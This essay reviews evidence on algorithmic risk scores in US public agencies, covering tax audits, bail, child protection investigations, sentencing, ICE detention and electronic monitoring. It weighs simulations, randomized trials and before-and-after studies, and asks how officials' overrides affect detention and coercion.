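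Every model in the study could select the same share of taxpayers for audit, 0.644 percent, or about 1.1 million people a year. In the table, "compliant" taxpayers are those who had not understated their tax by more than $200. The counts of people are each model's error rate multiplied by that number of audits.

| Model | What it predicts | Compliant taxpayers audited | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
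| Simple model, similar to the agency's traditional method | Whether someone understated their tax | 12.8% of audits (about 144,000 people) | $6.1 billion |
| Flexible machine-learning model | Whether someone understated their tax | 3.5% (about 39,000) | $3.1 billion |
| Flexible machine-learning model | How much they understated it by | 23.3% (about 262,000) | $10.2 billion |

Replacing the simple model with the flexible one spares about 105,000 compliant taxpayers a year from audit, which is the kind of benefit supporters of better tools promise. It also halves the revenue and changes who is audited. Under the simple model, audit rates rise with income. Under the flexible one, audits are concentrated on lower-middle and middle incomes, and the top fifth of earners are left alone. The flexible model is very good at identifying people who have almost certainly made some error, but most of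 those errors are small.

Using the same kind of model to predict the amount owed shifted audits back to high earners and more than tripled the revenue, but it also led to audits of over six times as many compliant people. Which model counts as more accurate depends on what the agency wants to find. An agency that most wants to avoid auditing compliant taxpayers would choose the model in the second row, and one that wants to collect unpaid tax from the rich would choose the model in the third.

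Black and colleagues also tried to correct the tilt towards middle incomes directly. A rule that audit rates must never fall as income rises barely worsened the flexible model's results, with revenue of $3.0 billion and 4 percent of audits going to compliant people. A common fairness rule from computer science, which requires an equal chance of catching a non-compliant taxpayer at every income level, did much worse, cutting revenue to $0.7 billion and raising the share of audits going to compliant people to 12.4 percent.

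Considering cost has the opposite effect. The agency audits many low-income taxpayers cheaply by post, and when the researchers chose audits for the highest return per dollar spent, nearly all fell on people with low incomes. This resembles the argument about the falling price of surveillance, since in both cases the state directs its attention to where it costs less. The agency keeps its real method secret, so the simulation's simple model is an approximation, and even random audits miss some evasion by high earners.

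### Is arrest a good measure of crime?

Critics object that researchers train and test these tools on police records, which, as in Harcourt's ratchet effect, exaggerate offending where officers look hardest. A model trained on arrests will then score people there as riskier, and a test against later arrests will seem to confirm the score. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) applies this worry to stop-and-frisk. The people in the stop records do not represent the city, because patrol levels differed between precincts and individual officers may have been biased. Some recorded reasons for a stop, such as "furtive movement", may be stand-ins for discrimination.

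Researchers usually respond to concerns about police discretion and patrol patterns by predicting outcomes that police do not control. Goel and colleagues recorded whether the officer found a weapon, which leaves less room for discretion than an arrest does. The main New York bail results use missed court dates, which do not depend on where officers patrol. The tax study used random audits.

This reply deals with the problem of measuring outcomes better than the problem of who is in the data. Finding a weapon is a fairly objective outcome, but officers can find one only on people they have stopped. Records of missed court dates count a person who forgot the same as one who fled. The bail study's results for violent crime still depend on arrests, and its national results partly do. Random selection would solve both problems, as it did for taxes, but American police cannot easily use it because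 the Fourth Amendment generally forbids random searches. Supporters can reasonably say that the objection weakens these simulations without overturning them, especially the finding that officers stopped thousands of people who had nothing on them.

### The bail trial in Dane County

Simulations assume that officials follow the formula's recommendations. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what happens when a judge is free to ignore them. A2J Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, ran the trial with the county from 2017. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout with the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation of either release on a signature (a promise to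 return) or cash bail. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers because only the clerk saw them.

Assignment continued for 30 months. The published analysis covers 1,891 defendants from the first 12 months, each followed for a year.

| | Judge without printout (943 cases) | Judge with printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Release on signature | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
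| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Defendant missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants. The gap in violent crime was 11 cases. They found hints that the tool made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men who had high scores, but such patterns in small groups can easily arise by chance.

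Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data to ask whether the tool would have done better alone. The tool never decided a case by itself in the trial, so they used the cases where the judge and the recommendation agreed, and calculated the best and worst possible results for the cases where the two differed. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30 percent of cases without seeing it and in 24 percent after seeing it. In most of the disagreements, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge did not require it. Across all the cases, the tool recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, and the judge required it from 25 percent.

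Following the tool would therefore have meant cash bail for about 200 more people. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that this would have produced significantly more false positives without significantly reducing wrongly lenient decisions. On new violent crime, the judge alone does better as long as one unnecessary cash bail counts at least about a third as much as one wrongly lenient release. No weighting the researchers tried made the tool clearly better.

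They also gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge. Current models are far stronger, but in this test they would have seen only the same dozen or so facts on age, charges and criminal record. The judge also had a police affidavit about the arrest and could hear from lawyers on both sides.

The two studies compared different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the New York simulation, in which the model easily beat the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues let the model jail only as many people as the judges did. In Dane County, officials chose which scores would trigger a recommendation of cash bail, and they set the threshold low enough to include far more people than the judge would have. A higher threshold would have removed many of the false positives. The trial is therefore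 weak evidence against the predictions and stronger evidence against the recommendations based on them. Cash bail also differs from jail, since some defendants pay it and go home.

The evidence is also provisional. It covers less than half of the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method. The same judge handled cases with and without the printout, so any general lesson the judge learned from the printouts could have carried over to the cases without them, making the two groups look more alike than they should.

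### The child protection trials

The strongest experimental evidence that better predictions can spare people harm comes from child protection. US child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect. An investigation brings an official into the home and can end with a child in foster care, while families the agency does not investigate often never learn that anyone reported them. A needless investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, and a missed case can leave a child in danger.

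Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports and chose about 30 percent of the families to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. Workers could ignore it, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

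The researchers judged the results using hospital records from the whole state rather than the agency's own records. They counted visits that tend to go with maltreatment, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that proper care would have prevented. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer injury admissions. An index that combined six such measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. The share of children with the worst hospital histories fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent.

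The agency achieved this without investigating more families. The score changed which families the teams chose to investigate, and several results suggest that they chose better. Children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than comparable children whose cases were decided without the score. When teams did investigate, they found an injury on about 11 percent of children, up from 6 percent. Because the total number of investigations was fixed, investigating more children who had been hurt meant investigating fewer who had not.

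The effect on low-risk families was largest for Black children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar one. With the score, the gap almost disappeared, and the researchers found no sign that these children came to more harm. If the finding is right, a more accurate picture of families' histories spared many of them an unwarranted investigation. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

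Teams did not investigate high-scoring children any more often than before. Many of those children already had open cases, and a high score based on old reports does not justify a visit if the new report describes nothing illegal. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving workers from having to piece together a family's past. Meeting notes show that teams with the score talked more about who had custody and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

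They then estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the score, children would probably have been no safer than they were when workers used it freely. Hispanic and low-income families would have faced significantly more investigations than when workers had no score. As in Dane County, following the tool mechanically would have placed a heavier burden on some people for no clear benefit. Unlike in Dane County, officials in Colorado did better with the tool than without it.

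The fall in the harm index is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the fall in injuries narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. Reports of the same children to the agency fell by only 5 percent, which could be chance. However, all six measures improved, and the result held up when the researchers combined them in other ways. A technical fault also hid the score from the team for 11 percent of the children who should have had one, and those children did no better than the children without a score, as one would expect if the score itself caused the improvement.

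A second trial had a different outcome. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest risk and made little difference to the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence of wider racial gaps.

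In Northampton, a better prediction led the state to take more children from their homes, with no matching fall elsewhere. That may well have been right, since fewer reports of maltreatment followed, but foster placement is among the most coercive things an agency can do. The most likely reason for the contrast with Colorado is that the two agencies differed in how freely they could expand their work. Legal, financial and time limits kept the number of investigations in Colorado roughly constant, much as a fixed number of jail beds constrains a court. If the supervisors in Northampton had more freedom to add placements and services, the score gave them reasons to do so.

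### Obedience, capacity and time

The simulations assume that judges would comply with the tool, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. The Dane County judge did not, and judges in Kentucky and Virginia have also overridden their tools. The effect on the jail population depends on which recommendations judges override. Suppose judges currently jail 1,000 people and a tool recommends releasing 500 of them and jailing 80 others, which would cut the jail population by 42 percent. If judges accept every recommendation to jail but only one in five recommendations to release, they free 100 people, jail 80 and end up with 980. If they accept one in ten, the jail population grows to 1,030. A judge who expects blame for a release that goes wrong has a reason to behave in roughly this way.

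Simulations also don't show how many people officials would choose to coerce, because researchers set the numbers, including the 41.8 percent cut in jailing, the 6 percent of stops and the 1.1 million audits. They leave out changes in people's behaviour too. People who carry weapons might learn which streets the model flags and avoid them, which is the kind of response that worried Harcourt.

Trials do observe real officials, but the designs used so far compare cases within one office, where every case shares the same budget, staff and law. Suppose the Colorado county had been so pleased with its score that it hired more investigators and began visiting 40 percent of reported families, up from 30. This would have affected families with and without a score alike, so the difference between the two groups would have stayed at zero. Such a trial can show whether a tool improves choices within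 a given workload, but it can easily miss the tool's effect on the workload. It also starts with people whom the police have already arrested or a caller has already reported, so it cannot show whether the existence of a tool encourages more arrests or calls.

The studies also cover a narrow range of places and periods. Grimon and Mills note that the Dane County analysis covers a single judge. The county in their own study is 92 percent white, is richer than the national average and investigates 30 percent of reports, compared with about half nationally. An agency that already investigates most reports might use a score to drop the weakest ones, which would be better for families, or it might have enough staff to investigate more.

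The Colorado county gave the score to all its teams when the trial ended, and other agencies have since adopted the tool. In 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families published an issue brief on the opportunities for predictive risk modelling in child welfare, according to FREOPP, a US think tank. To learn whether wider use brings more families under investigation, researchers would need to give the score to some counties but not others, then count every investigation in both groups for several years.

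## Before-and-after studies in courts and immigration detention

Governments usually give a tool to every judge or officer at once, by passing a law or updating software, rather than assigning it at random. Researchers then compare decisions before and after the change. Unlike the trials, this method can detect a change in the total number of people jailed. But other things often change at the same time, so the better studies also follow a group of cases that the change did not affect.

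### Kentucky's default

In June 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a defendant's risk score when they set bail. For defendants with a low or moderate score, the default became release without money bail, though judges could depart from it. The law professor Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had always followed the default, 90 percent of defendants would have been released immediately without paying anything, but 29 percent were.

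The law changed judges' decisions at first. Release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after it took effect, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

The share of defendants who were released by any route rose only slightly. Some of those whom judges excused from money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home, so the law saved them money but did not change whether they were released. That may explain much of the gap between the two figures.

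Missed court dates and pretrial crime also went up. If the law had helped judges sort defendants better, they could have released a few more people without those increases, as the New York simulation suggested. Instead, judges seem to have raised the threshold for detention and sorted defendants as before. That would make sense, since Kentucky judges already had risk scores before 2011 and the law mainly set rules for using them.

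Kentucky also tried taking the judge out of the decision by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, with no bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be chance. These were minor cases, so the same rule might do worse with serious ones. Still, an automatic rule that nobody could override reduced detention far more clearly than a score that judges were free to ignore.

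### A recommendation without a new prediction

Most studies cannot separate officials' responses to a tool's prediction from their responses to the advice attached to it, because officials receive both at once. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the state added recommendations without changing how it calculated risk. Low-risk and moderate-risk defendants began to receive a recommendation against money bail. High-risk defendants did not, so they serve as the comparison group.

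Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to the comparison group, and by about 40 percent for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, so it should have had no effect if judges used the tool only to learn how risky someone was.

Those figures could be too high because the law also required judges to look at the scores, which some may have ignored before. To estimate how often judges had already used them, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Any jump in judges' decisions at that line must come from the label. The size of the jump before and after the law suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases,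 Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation alone at 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the upper line.

A simpler check gives a similar result. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. A judge doesn't need software to see that these defendants are low-risk.

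Albright's explanation is that if a released person commits a crime, a judge who released them against all advice takes all the blame, while a judge who followed an official recommendation shares it with whoever wrote the recommendation. The results fit this account but do not prove it, because judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted. Albright's data end in 2013, before most of the fading that Stevenson found, so the estimate describes the early years and the effect may have shrunk since.

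If recommendations influence detention because they shield decision-makers from blame, a recommendation to release can reduce needless detention even when the prediction behind it is no better than before. Officials who want more people in jail could use the same protection by recommending detention.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia brought risk scores into sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of non-violent felonies, a low score produced a recommendation to divert them from jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Judges still made the final decision in both cases.

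Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version (Stevenson and Doleac 2019), non-violent offenders who scored just low enough for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion were diverted, however, and judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores, so total incarceration for non-violent offenders stayed the same.

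If a court jails the same number of people but chooses those more likely to reoffend, crime should fall. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and they considered three possible explanations.

- Prison might make high-risk people more likely to offend, which would cancel out the benefit of locking them up. The data did not support this. Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.
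- The score might predict badly. Even a formula that the researchers built themselves explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending, though it could still separate many lower-risk people from higher-risk ones.
- Judges might want something other than the lowest possible crime rate. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy.

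The third reason has the strongest evidence. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' likelihood of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by 12 percent relative to those of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, these increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent. Stevenson and Doleac argue that simulations such as the New York one may therefore treat deliberate mercy as a failure to predict.

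A tool can correctly predict that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend even though the law holds that someone that young deserves a shorter sentence, so following an accurate prediction can still cause wrongful harm. According to the 2024 version of the paper, strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

Virginia designed its sex offender tool only to permit longer sentences, but sentences for sex offenders fell on average, because judges shortened sentences for low scorers by more than they lengthened them for high scorers. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, which is close to Albright's explanation. Several judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have.

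The statewide averages also hide large differences between courtrooms. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool and disagreed about whether to use it at all. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities statewide, but they did find one in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because judges there were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants with the same score.

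### Whether overrides improve on the tool

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often departed from their tools' recommendations. Whether that was good depends on whether the judges had useful information that the tools lacked. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool.

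Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's record with what the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Because the release rates match, a judge's strictness doesn't affect the comparison, which measures only how well the judge chooses whom to release. For defendants whom the judges jailed, the researchers estimated misconduct from similar defendants who happened to get a more lenient judge.

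When judges overrode the tool, 90 percent of them did worse than it would have done alone. The other 10 percent beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

The two groups of judges were similar in age, politics and experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, none of which the tool used, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges also became much more likely to jail low-risk people in other cases, with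 no detectable reduction in misconduct. A tool does not add needless detentions in this way.

Stevenson and Doleac's objection that judges may have goals other than predicting misconduct, such as sparing the young, is weaker here. The law requires bail judges to consider only misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at defendants of different ages, races and charges.

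The Dane County judge, who seemed to do better than the tool, is not necessarily an exception. That judge may have been among the skilled tenth. The tool there was also set to be harsher than the judge, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their study does not show whether a city that followed its tool's recommendations would jail more people or fewer.

### New Jersey's law and New Jersey's score

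Supporters of risk tools often point to New Jersey, which reorganised its bail system on January 1, 2017. Courts began using the Public Safety Assessment, but the state also nearly abolished money bail, let judges hold dangerous defendants without bail, set time limits for bringing cases to trial and created a programme to monitor people on release.

The research organisation MDRC evaluated the changes in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019). Arnold Ventures, which developed the Public Safety Assessment, paid for the study. According to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*, the number of people who spent ten or more days in jail fell by a third.

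Some of the improvement began before anyone reached a courtroom. Advancing Pretrial's *A Deeper Look* reports that police made fewer arrests, mainly for low-level matters such as public-order offences, and issued more citations, which order people to come to court without taking them into custody. It also reports fewer jail bookings, whereas Law360 reports no initial effect on their number. Either way, judges' use of scores cannot have caused a fall in arrests.

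The rest of the fall could have come from several parts of the package. Unpaid bail is a much more common reason for pretrial detention than a refusal of release, so abolishing money bail could free many people even without a risk score. Trial deadlines directly shorten long stays. The new power to hold people without bail could have offset some of these reductions.

No published figure separates the effect of the risk score from the effect of the other legal changes, and the study's design cannot produce one, because every defendant in the state came under all the changes on the same day. Cindy Redcross, who directs MDRC's criminal justice research, described the reform to The Press of Atlantic City as "an ambitious package" that included the virtual end of money bail. MDRC's study of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, does not settle the matter either. It can show what happens when a court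 replaces one tool with another, because the county was already using a risk assessment when it adopted the Public Safety Assessment.

Kentucky offers the best evidence of how much the score itself contributed. Judges there had a score and a lenient default but could still set money bail, and they released only slightly more people. On that evidence, the law probably accounts for most of the change in New Jersey. Supporters could plausibly reply, though nobody has tested it, that legislators would never have given up money bail without a tool to replace it. In that case, the score mattered politically even if it changed few decisions in court.

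### The immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it believes it can deport. For many of them, officers must decide whether to detain or release the person until an immigration judge hears the case. Since about 2012, ICE software has scored each person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public and recommended what to do. At first it could recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor.

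Around 2015, ICE seems to have removed bond from the software's possible recommendations. On June 5, 2017, it also removed release and made the software refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. After that, the software recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made just before and just after that date. Release, including release on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who still tried to release someone.

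An ICE spokesperson said that officers always make the final decision, according to the ABA Journal, and this was formally true. But Hausman's figures show that ICE officers used their freedom to disagree very differently from judges.

| | Overrode the milder recommendation | Overrode the harsher recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges, in a study Hausman cites | 12% | Over half |
| Virginia sentencing judges | 57% | 27% |
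| ICE officers | Well over half, while it existed | Almost never |

The bail judges mostly used their discretion to release people, while ICE officers used theirs almost entirely to detain them, so human review at ICE offered little protection against a harsher software setting. Hausman suggests that the difference may arise because judges, unlike ICE officers, do not answer to the people who configure the software.

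Albright cautions that ICE changed its predictions and recommendations at the same time, so the halving cannot be attributed to the recommendations alone. Hausman agrees that the effects of the new flight-risk scores and the new recommendations cannot be separated. This matters for studying how people respond to recommendations, but less for the question of state power, because either way managers changed thousands of decisions by editing a program, without a new law or any public announcement.

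The most detailed evidence comes from *Velesaca v. Decker*, a case in which people ICE had arrested argued that its New York office had secretly stopped releasing anyone. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed ICE's data for them, and the judge, Hellerstein (2020), reproduced the figures in the opinion.

| New York office | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
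| Everyone: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| Everyone: bond set | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Low flight risk and low danger: released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low flight risk and low danger: bond set | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Low flight risk and low danger: held without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

The bottom rows matter most here. They cover people whom ICE's own software rated as low risk on both counts, a rating only about 6 percent of people received before the change. If the office had kept holding 53 percent of them, it would have held about 171 of the 322 in the later period. It held 310, roughly 140 more, even though the software still rated them low risk.

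ICE denied having such a policy. Its deputy field director in New York said that officers considered each case individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. Judge Hellerstein answered that ICE had not claimed this share jumped in 2017, so the share could not explain an abrupt change. The regulations require an individual decision, and ICE did not argue that a blanket policy would be lawful. In March 2020 he ordered the office not to apply any practice stricter than those it had used before June 6, 2017. The ruling was preliminary and found that the plaintiffs would probably win.

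The software cannot explain all of the fall in releases in New York, because the whole country used it and the New York office's fall was much steeper than the national one. Some of that difference comes from the method, as the New York figures average over several years and Hausman's national estimate compares decisions close to the date of the change. The office had also released around 40 percent of the people it arrested in 2013 and 2014, so part of the decline came before June 2017. Most likely, local managers wanted fewer releases and the new settings made that easier.

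A court order also failed to restore the old practice for long. ICE settled the case in 2022 and agreed to consider release for everyone the settlement covered. In March 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court with ICE data. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), they argued that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent. A federal judge then ordered ICE to draw up a plan for complying, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* by The Bronx Defenders, which represented the plaintiffs.

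Some critics think the tool was never a real measure of risk. Evans and Koulish (2020), who were the first to publish how it worked, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that its formula followed enforcement policy and political preference. Government inspectors worried instead that ICE might be releasing dangerous people. Their 2024 report found that ICE had done no risk assessment for 33 percent of the people it detained, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. That makes it hard to argue that the score decides who stays in detention.

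### The proponents' defence

In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group that had promoted risk tools, called for courts to abolish them. It argued that they made weak guesses drawn from a racist system look scientific. Desmarais and two colleagues, including John Monahan, wrote a reply that other researchers supported. Monahan had documented how unevenly Virginia judges used their tool.

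Defenders of the tools point out that bail law requires judges to consider risk anyway, so abolishing the tools would leave judges to guess. A published formula is also easier to inspect and correct than a judge's instincts. Angelova and colleagues' results support this part of the defence, at least for most judges.

Desmarais and colleagues also argue that tools reduce detention, citing a meta-analysis by Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release*. It pooled the results of 22 studies and showed that, overall, places that adopted a tool locked up slightly fewer people. But the reduction was no longer statistically significant once the researchers dropped the studies with a high risk of bias. They also found too little research to say how the tools affect racial disparities. The meta-analysis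 is therefore stronger evidence that tools don't generally increase detention than that they reduce it.

Where jail populations did not fall, Desmarais and colleagues blame judges who would not release people regardless of their scores, and they argue that following the tools would have led to more releases. Whether following a tool leads to more releases depends on the recommendations people have written into it. Kentucky's default would have freed 90 percent of defendants, and strict adherence in Virginia would have meant less incarceration. But the Dane County tool was harsher than the judge, and ICE officers who followed their tool after June 2017 detained nearly everyone.

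Proponents can fairly say that ICE broke the rules they propose. They want agencies to test their tools regularly, publish how the tools work and let people see and challenge their own scores, and a quiet change to the software would have broken the rule on openness. But Stevenson and Doleac conclude that risk tools are unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a real penalty for ignoring the recommendations. A penalty strong enough to make judges follow lenient advice would also make them follow harsh advice if a later government rewrote it. Desmarais and colleagues also call for a presumption that defendants go free before trial, which a legislature could put in a statute so that officials could not remove it with a software update.

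## Studies of police risk lists and electronic monitoring

A judge who sees a risk score can order electronic monitoring instead of jail or release. Police departments have also used scores to list people to visit or watch. Both measures are milder than jail, so each can either replace a harsher measure or bring more people under state control, as Cohen found with the diversion schemes of the 1970s.

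### How a middle score leads to a monitor

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, runs the largest local electronic monitoring programme in the United States. Its court began using the Public Safety Assessment in July 2015, and a local "decision-making framework" turns a defendant's scores into a recommendation. *Mind the Gap* (2023), a statistical paper that uses the county's data, describes how the predicted chance of missing court affects the recommendation on monitoring. The framework places monitoring between release and jail, so people with middling scores are the natural candidates for it.

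An intermediate risk score often means the tool can't predict what someone will do. Suppose 20 percent of defendants would miss court. A tool with almost no predictive power would score nearly everyone at about 20 percent, while a perfect tool would score everyone at 0 or 100 percent. If officials recommend a monitor for everyone who scores between 10 and 30 percent, a more accurate tool should put fewer people on monitors, as long as nobody widens that range.

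Judges can also identify a middle group of defendants without a formula. In June 2013, during a jail-overcrowding crisis, Cook County introduced a type of bond that let defendants leave jail without paying if they wore an electronic monitor. It soon made up 29 percent of bonds at the county's central bond court. Judges probably liked it partly because the sheriff ran the programme and was responsible if something went wrong.

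### What monitors did in Cook County

In *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, Rivera (2022) used the court's rota to estimate the effect of these monitors. One judge heard all the cases at the central bond court each day, and seven judges shared the work on an irregular schedule, so the date largely decided which judge a defendant got. Because some judges ordered monitors more often than others, similar defendants ended up at home, on a monitor or in jail depending on the day they came to court. Rivera checked that defendants' charges, records and other characteristics were almost unrelated to which judge they got. The bond judge also handled the same defendant later in only 0.2 percent of cases, so the judge could hardly affect the outcome except through the bond decision.

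Electronic monitoring can replace either release or jail, and Rivera estimated the two effects separately. The table covers 51,348 felony cases from July 2013 to December 2015. "Jail" means the defendant was still held after a week because bail had not been paid. Each figure is a change in percentage points for defendants whose treatment depended on which judge they got.

| | Monitor instead of release | Monitor instead of jail |
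|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | −5.5 | +7.0 |
| Faced a new case before trial | +7.1 | +16.0 |
| Received a sentence of incarceration | No clear change | −4.9 |

Among people who would otherwise have been in jail, monitoring led to more misconduct, as expected, since people in jail can't miss court or shoplift. A second method, which covers a wider range of defendants, gave a smaller rise in new cases of 6.5 points and no rise in serious charges. Defendants on monitors also did better in court, perhaps because people in jail have less bargaining power in plea negotiations. Rivera concludes that monitoring is probably an adequate substitute for jail. *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?* (Williams and Weatherburn, 2022), which also compared judges, found a more favourable result for convicted non-violent offenders in Australia. Those who served their sentence on a monitor were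 22 percentage points less likely to reoffend within five years than those who went to prison.

The case for monitors is much weaker for people who would otherwise have been released without one. Monitored people missed fewer court dates, but Rivera notes that text-message reminders also have large effects without coercing anyone. They also faced more new cases, though some of that increase may not reflect more crime, because monitored people are easier to catch and arrests can rise while crime falls. Under the second method, charges for minor crimes fell by 3 points for the average defendant, but charges for breaking the rules of release rose by 3.2 points, which roughly cancels the gain if all cases count equally. Rivera found no significant effect on serious crime.

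The programme was a strict form of house arrest. Defendants generally needed approval two days ahead to leave home for work or school, and they had to accept searches without a warrant. About 18 percent of monitored defendants faced a new case before trial, and in about one in eight of those cases the only charge was a violation of the rules. That comes to roughly 2 percent of everyone monitored, not counting people who went back to jail for a violation without a new charge. Critics often cite a much higher figure from Los Angeles County. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *Not an alternative*, 94 percent of people who failed to complete monitoring there went back to jail for technical violations and not for a new arrest. But this is a share of those who failed, so it doesn't show how many of the people on monitors went back.

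The number of recorded violations also depends on the threshold for counting one. In January 2026, Cook County lowered the minimum absence that counts as a major violation from 48 hours to three, and the number of people it recorded as absent went up. The Circuit Court of Cook County (2026) says that the total volume of alarms did not rise, and concludes that it is detecting more violations and that people are not committing more. Some of the people it now reports to a judge would previously have faced no consequences for the same conduct. The court also counts a flat battery or a lost connection as an absence, so a person can be recorded as absent while at home. In a 2021 analysis of the sheriff's programme, more than 80 percent of alerts were false.

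### Who would have gone home anyway

Whether the programme as a whole reduced coercion depends on how many of the people monitored would otherwise have been jailed and how many would have been released. In an interview for Arnold Ventures' *Analyzing the Effects of Electronic Pretrial Monitoring*, Rivera put the split at "around fifty-fifty". By the rule of thumb from Cohen's diversion schemes, monitoring at that split reduces the total burden on defendants only if it is less than half as bad as jail. Most defendants would probably say it is, even with house arrest, but the half who would otherwise have been released bore the burden of monitoring while the other half benefited.

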